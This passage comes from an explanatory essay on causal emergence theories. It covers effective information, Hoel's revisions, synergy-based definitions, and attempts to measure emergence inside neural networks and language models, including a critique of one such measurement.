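Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that the grouping with the highest EI may distort the system. It can merge states that behave differently, as it did with states 3 and 4 in the first example. When it does, running the system and then grouping its states may give a different result from grouping the states first and then applying the macro rule.

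Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, a paper from 24 November, accept that the original theory had no safeguard against this. They would require the macro rule to reproduce the micro level's grouped behaviour, and the macro state to be detailed enough to stand in for the micro states it summarises. The squeezer's prediction test already enforces something like the second requirement.

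The singular-value theory avoids the objection by not choosing a grouping, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues called the result "an intrinsic and objective property of Markov dynamics". Liu and Zhang make the more modest claim that the singular values show that a good coarse-graining exists but don't provide one. Cutting off the small values leaves a matrix that may contain negative numbers, which can't be probabilities. Getting macro states also requires clustering the states whose rows are alike along the main directions, and the 2024 paper gives a procedure for this.

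Liu and Zhang then define emergence generally as occurring when a permissible coarse-graining does more than rename things and improves a property the researcher specified. The property need not involve causation or change over time. They grouped each of two 450-node networks into nine communities and compared three measures of how well connected the networks were. All three rose in the network with loosely linked communities but fell in the one whose communities formed a ring, so coarse-graining does not automatically produce emergence.

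Whether emergence is found therefore still depends on the observer's choice of coarse-graining, and now also on the choice of property. Liu and Zhang warn that without independent reasons for these choices, a finding of emergence may only mean that "a preferred description scores better by a preferred measure". This is a considerable retreat from the 2024 claim, and it seems right, since even the singular values depend on which states the researcher listed.

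### The equal weights

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the more damaging objection that the weights of the macro states should follow from those of the micro states. In the four-state example, equal weights on the micro states give A a weight of 3/4 and B a weight of 1/4. With these weights, the macro description carries 0.81 bits, exactly as much as the micro description. The whole gain of 0.19 bits came from resetting the weights of A and B to 1/2 each. More generally, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality implies that grouping states cannot create information if the weights carry over.

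In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) defends equal weights at each level. If macro weights had to follow from micro ones, he argues, anyone assessing how a light switch affects a bulb would have to account for the number of atoms in each. But he concedes that a theory of causal emergence should not rely on equal weights, and he has revised his own so that it no longer does, first in the 2025 preprint *Causal Emergence 2.0*.

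The new version combines determinism, which is high when each state has a predictable successor, and specificity, which is high when different states have different successors. Both run from 0 to 1, and Hoel adds them and subtracts 1. With equal weights, the result is EI divided by log₂N, which rises from 0.41 to 1 in the four-state example. With Aaronson's weights, it still rises, from 0.41 to 0.81. The new version also shows a gain in the paired system, where the old measure showed none. Hoel gives a similar case with two groups of four states.

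This answers the objection only by changing what counts as a gain. Under Aaronson's weights, both descriptions still carry 0.81 bits, and the score rises because the maximum has fallen from 2 bits to 1. Someone could accept every number and still regard a macro description as a convenient compression. Hoel replies that prediction and causation are different, and that a macro state can be a more certain cause even when the micro state predicts everything.

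*Consilience in Causation*, which Hoel cites, reports that causal emergence appears under more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields, and that EI is the most conservative of them. The result therefore does not depend on one formula. But the measures are less independent than they may appear, because Hoel himself says they all combine the same two ingredients.

Hoel's revised theory also follows a path from the finest description to the coarsest and measures the gain from each step, whereas the 2013 version picked out a single best level. A system whose gains are spread over many steps has high "emergent complexity". One system with structure at intermediate levels scored 2.56 bits, while a similar system without it scored 1.67. The result still depends on which path the researcher follows, and searching all the possible levels is as impractical as before. As a shortcut,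 Hoel adapts the singular-value method of Zhang and colleagues.

### Wholes and parts

Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed a rival definition in 2020 that stays closer to the everyday meaning of emergence. Their theory divides the information that a system's parts carry about its future into redundant information, which several parts share; unique information, which only one part has; and synergistic information, which is available only from parts taken together. According to *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the resulting measure is the sum of downward causation, which is what the whole alone predicts about the future of individual parts, and causal decoupling, which is what it predicts about its own future as a whole. Their theory does not need a coarse-graining beforehand, although Hoel's does, as the review article *Emergence* (2025) notes.

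Zhang and colleagues object that a full calculation must go through every combination of variables, and that the quicker approximation needs a macro variable chosen in advance, which brings back the original problem. They also point out, as Hoel does, that the measure uses observed data, so the result reflects how often the system visited each state as well as the system's laws.

In May 2026 Yang and colleagues brought the two approaches together by dividing up EI itself. Giving every combination of states equal weight makes the parts statistically independent, so redundancy disappears and only unique and synergistic information remain:

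synergy = EI(all parts → target) − the sum of EI(each part → target)

If the target is a single part of the system, the formula measures downward causation. The simplest case of synergy is a switch that turns on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Neither input alone gives any information about the switch, but together they determine it, so all of the EI, which is one bit, is synergy.

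The paired system from earlier shows how far synergy differs from causal emergence. Its four states can be labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the two digits treated as parts. If the states are paired by first digit, that digit alone carries the full bit and synergy is zero. If 00 is paired with 11 and 01 with 10, neither digit alone predicts anything, and the full bit is synergy. The transition matrices in the two cases differ only in the order of the states, so they have the same EI and singular values. Those measures depend only on how states lead to other states, while synergy also depends on how the states are made up of parts, as the phrase "more than the sum of its parts" requires.

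Yang and colleagues did find a connection between the two. They designed a network of six on-off nodes in three pairs, with many synergistic influences between the nodes. Merging each pair into one macro node absorbed these influences and left a simple cycle of three nodes, with no synergy and 3 bits of EI, the maximum for a system of that size. They built the network so that this grouping would work, and it is not yet known how often systems not designed for the purpose behave the same way.

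## Can causal emergence be found inside a neural network?

Zhang's group has mostly used neural networks to look for emergence in other systems, rather than studying the networks themselves. Its squeezer networks learn macro descriptions of systems such as the weight on a spring. The later version, NIS+, reduced 100 signals from brain scans to one macro variable when people were watching the same film clip, and to seven when they were at rest. These results don't show whether the squeezer itself, or any other network, has a macro level with stronger causal laws than those of its individual units.

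### Links to machine learning

Zhang and his co-authors discussed both uses in their survey. Yuan and colleagues explain that programs for identifying causal emergence have much in common with programs from three other areas of AI. The first is causal representation learning, which extracts causes and effects from raw data. For example, a program receives only pictures of a robot arm and coloured blocks, and must work out the variables behind the pictures and how they affect one another. The second is causal model abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model can replace a detailed one. The third is reinforcement learning with world models, in which a program learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions.

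The comparison with causal representation learning is the most detailed. The macro variables correspond to the causal variables, and the coarse-graining corresponds to the encoder, which turns pictures into variables. But causal representation learning assumes that a real causal mechanism produced the data, whereas in causal emergence the macro variables may only be a convenient description of the data. Causal emergence also allows feedback loops, which the usual causal diagrams forbid, and ignores hidden common causes.

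Yuan and colleagues also ask whether effective information (EI) could help networks cope with unfamiliar data. Suppose a network learns to recognise cows from photographs that nearly all show grass. Grass then predicts the label "cow", although it has nothing to do with whether an animal is a cow. Giving every combination of animal and background equal weight removes this correlation, because cows on sand count as much as cows on grass. This proposal is for training better networks and would not by itself identify a macro level inside one.

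They propose no calculation for large language models. The closest they come is a remark that a network stores what it has learned in its structure and parameters, so studying these may reveal properties of the system that produced the data, rather than of the network itself.

Yang Mingzhe, then a master's student in Zhang's causal emergence group, addressed the question more directly in a half-hour talk on 17 June 2024, during the opening session of the "AI by Complexity" reading group. The talk covered "causal emergence for AI" and critical phenomena in networks. In the abstract that Swarma Club published, Yang argues that traditional information theory is not enough to explain how AI generalises, and that researchers need to find the causal mechanisms that make it work. He suggests treating a deep network as a complex system, measuring how it learns, and perhaps explaining emergence in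 it. *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (Marrow, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) is the only work on his reading list that measures EI between a network's own layers.

### What a calculation would need

To calculate causal emergence in a language model, a researcher would have to choose the micro states, the length of one time step, a way to put the model into each micro state equally often, and a way to group the micro states.

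The micro states could be the model's weights, or connection strengths. These stay fixed while the model answers questions, so the time step would have to be a step of training. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, almost all of which give useless networks. The result would also describe how the model learns rather than how it works once trained.

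Activations, the numbers units compute for a particular input, are closer to what the model does when it answers. If we treat each layer as a time step, the transition matrix changes at every step because each layer has its own weights, while Zhang's theory applies the same matrix repeatedly. The matrix would also be impossibly large, since a layer of 1,000 units has about 10⁹⁰³ states even if we round each activation to one of eight levels.

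If tokens were the micro states, each time step would add one token to the text. The same network would then act at every step, but its prediction depends on all the text so far, so the state has to be the whole text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible texts of only eight tokens.

The choice of time step also affects how grouping can raise EI. Moving from one layer to the next normally involves no randomness, so grouping can raise EI only by merging activations that have the same effect. Adding a token usually does involve randomness, because the program samples the token from the model's predicted probabilities.

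Weighting all states equally is a problem whichever states the researcher chooses. Nearly all random token sequences are gibberish, and random activations may put the model into conditions that no text would produce. Ordinary text avoids this, but the result then depends on which text the researcher picked, and it measures correlation instead of the effect of an intervention.

Grouping the units in a layer is hard because they have no natural neighbours to average over, and trying every grouping is infeasible. The squeezer could in principle learn a grouping, but it works only on small data sets. The singular-value method requires the transition matrix, which nobody can write down.

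### Measurements in small networks

Marrow and colleagues treated activations as the states and the passage from one layer to the next as the step. They set every unit in a layer to a random value, independently of the others, and calculated how much information about those values reached the next layer. They repeated this throughout training. Each calculation used 10 million random settings, and they studied very small networks to limit the computation. One had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units and classified iris flowers. The other had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units and recognised handwritten digits from 0 to 4, in images shrunk from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5.

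EI changed most while the loss was falling fastest, and was generally flat once the networks began to fit quirks of their training examples. The layers of the digit network also became more different from one another than those of the flower network, which had an easier task. When Marrow and colleagues added unnecessary layers, those layers changed little during training. These observations come from only three training runs of each network.

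They also found that in a single connection between units with a common S-shaped response, EI peaks at a weight of about 2.72, so the largest weight is not always the most influential. A much larger weight pushes the receiving unit to its limit for most inputs, so its output carries little information about the input.

Marrow and colleagues measured EI but not causal emergence, because they did not group the units and compare the two levels. They did compare each layer as a whole with its separate connections, by subtracting from the layer's EI the information that each connection carries. The difference was larger in the digit network, which suggests that the harder task needed more joint effects. This difference is closer to synergy than to a gain from coarse-graining.

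### An attempt on language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Emergence in Large Language Models*, studied four models with about 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. Their time step is the passage from one transformer block, a group of layers, to the next. In these models, the activations at each token draw on all the tokens before it. They therefore take the activations at the last token as the macro variable. For the micro variables they feed in the text so that each token in turn comes first, with nothing before it. The strength of emergence at a block is

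E = I(macro; next macro) − average of I(micro; next micro)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In their toy example, a rule scrambles a row of ones and zeros but preserves whether the number of ones is even. No single digit predicts its own next value, but the evenness of the row does, so E is 1 bit.

Chen and colleagues measured E on ordinary inputs without making interventions, so it is not EI. They estimated the mutual information with another neural network, which needed over 300,000 samples and about 40 minutes on one graphics card for each pair of activations. Many of their inputs were lists such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia," drawn from 25 countries. E was higher for longer lists and in larger models, and they concluded that this agrees with earlier findings about model size and context.

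However, the formula is flawed. To compare the whole with its parts, it should subtract the sum for the parts, but it subtracts the average. Four unrelated coins hold 4 bits together and 1 bit each, so a process that only copied them would score 3 bits, even though nothing connects the coins.

The estimates are also too high to be right. A model's activations at any position depend entirely on the text up to that point, so they can't contain more information than the text does. If all the lists are equally likely, the maximum in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different beginnings.

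| Position | Different beginnings | Maximum, in bits | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 XL | Gemma | OpenLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 25 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Second country | 600 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Third country | 13,800 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Fourth country | 303,600 | 18.2 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 44.1 | 52.3 |

The last four columns give the mutual information that Chen and colleagues estimated for each model. Up to the third country, the estimates are almost identical across models and fairly close to the maximum possible value, as they would be for any network that kept different lists distinct. They differ clearly only at the fourth country, where every estimate is far above that maximum. The rise with length therefore seems mostly to reflect the number of lists in the data set, and the effect of model size looks like an estimation error.

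Chen and colleagues also suggest a way to study models whose internals are not public that takes little compute. They fed text written by larger models into GPT-2 XL and found much higher values, up to 45.3 for Claude 3 Opus, than the 19.7 for human text. But the activations came from GPT-2 XL, so the values measure how that small model processes the text and are not direct evidence about the model that wrote it.

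### Measurements in 2026

More recent measurements use the rival theory of Rosas and colleagues, from *Reconciling emergences* (2020). It includes a practical test for a proposed macro variable V in a system with parts Y₁ to Y_N:

Ψ = I(V; next V) − Σᵢ I(Yᵢ; next V)

A positive Ψ establishes causal emergence in their sense, but a negative one does not rule it out. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) applies the test to a reservoir, a network whose internal connections normally stay fixed while another part learns from its activity. The reservoir's neurons are the parts, and the learned representation is V. The paper recalculates Ψ after every pass through the training data to track how it changes with learning.

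Subtracting the sum avoids the problem with the coins, but it can make Ψ too low because information shared by several neurons is subtracted more than once. If 100 neurons all carry the same bit, and V is that bit, Ψ is 1 − 100, or −99. Large networks tend to contain a lot of duplication, so Ψ can be negative even when a macro variable predicts its own future perfectly. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* treats a higher value as more emergence, and scales each value by the size of the first. A rise could therefore mean only that the neurons have become less alike. Researchers are still working on better ways to calculate emergence, as in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026).

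*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* reports that causal emergence in the activations of reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and reward, predicts how much reward they finally obtain. To simplify the calculation, it assumes bell-shaped distributions and essentially splits the activations into two halves and works with their averages. The result may be useful for forecasting reward, but it does not identify the macro variables that an agent uses. As a future application, Hoel suggests using his revised theory to analyse structure at several scales, which could contribute to AI safety and to interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

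### The case for requiring simpler variables

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that nobody should call a language model's ability emergent without identifying internal variables that explain its behaviour and "screen off" the individual weights and activations. This means that once we know the variables, the weights and activations add nothing the prediction needs. The standard comes from cases like fluids, where an engineer can predict how water flows from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without following any molecule. The change that produces such variables in a language model does not have to be sudden.

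They list five conditions, and expect at least some of them to hold in any case of emergence:

- adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description;
- the system changes abruptly to such an organisation;
- the system makes use of compressed internal representations;
- it finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- it can use what it gained from one task on different ones.

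A jump in test scores does not establish any of these, because it describes the model's output. Krakauer and colleagues compare it to a computer program that starts working only when the programmer adds the final loop. The program's performance jumps, but nothing has emerged. They think training on enormous amounts of language may program a model in a similar way.

This is why they distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence. In knowledge-out systems, such as a quartz crystal, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour. In knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the complexity comes from the environment, and learning adjusts each part individually. Anyone who claims emergence then has to describe both the macro property and the small-scale mechanism that produces it, since the behaviour alone could result from many separate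 adjustments.

Krakauer and colleagues' best example in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is OthelloGPT. Researchers trained it only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that its activations represented the state of the board. This looks like a simpler internal variable that the network learned without being trained to represent it. But another study described the supposed board model as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues consider it weak evidence that the network uses such a model to predict moves. They find a result from an image-processing network more persuasive, because the structure of its learned features changed at the same point as its error. They therefore do not claim that emergence in neural networks is impossible.

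They treat emergent intelligence as a separate matter. They use the term to mean solving many problems with few ideas and little effort, so a model could outperform people at any number of tasks without being intelligent in this sense.

Causal emergence also requires a macro description of a single system, but the two standards can give different results. In the earlier system of two separate pairs, the macro description screens off the details, yet there is no causal emergence under the 2013 theory.

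Conversely, grouping states can raise EI even when the differences between them matter. In the first four-state example, states 1, 2 and 3 lead to one another at random and state 4 leads only to itself. If state 3 instead leads to all four states with equal probability, grouping the first three still raises EI, from 0.69 to 0.79 bits. But the system now has a one-in-four chance of moving from state 3 to state 4 in one step, and no chance of doing so from states 1 or 2. The safeguards that Liu and Zhang added in November 2026 would rule out a grouping like this, which brings Zhang's theory closer to the standard of Krakauer and colleagues.

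A researcher could test OthelloGPT against both standards by taking the board as the macro variable. They would set the internal representation to different board positions, check whether the predicted moves change accordingly, and compare the strength of that relationship with the one between individual activations. This would avoid searching through every possible grouping, though the researcher would still have to decide how often to set each position.

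The weakest part of the argument is the suggestion that training counts against emergence. Krakauer and colleagues accept flocking and the brain's visual filters as emergent, although evolution or learning produced both. Training should count against emergence only if it specified the macro property. OthelloGPT was trained to predict the next move and was never given a board. Yuan and colleagues treat adaptation as a cause of some emergent properties, including the influence of a whole on its parts, so on their view training would be no reason to deny that a language model has such properties.
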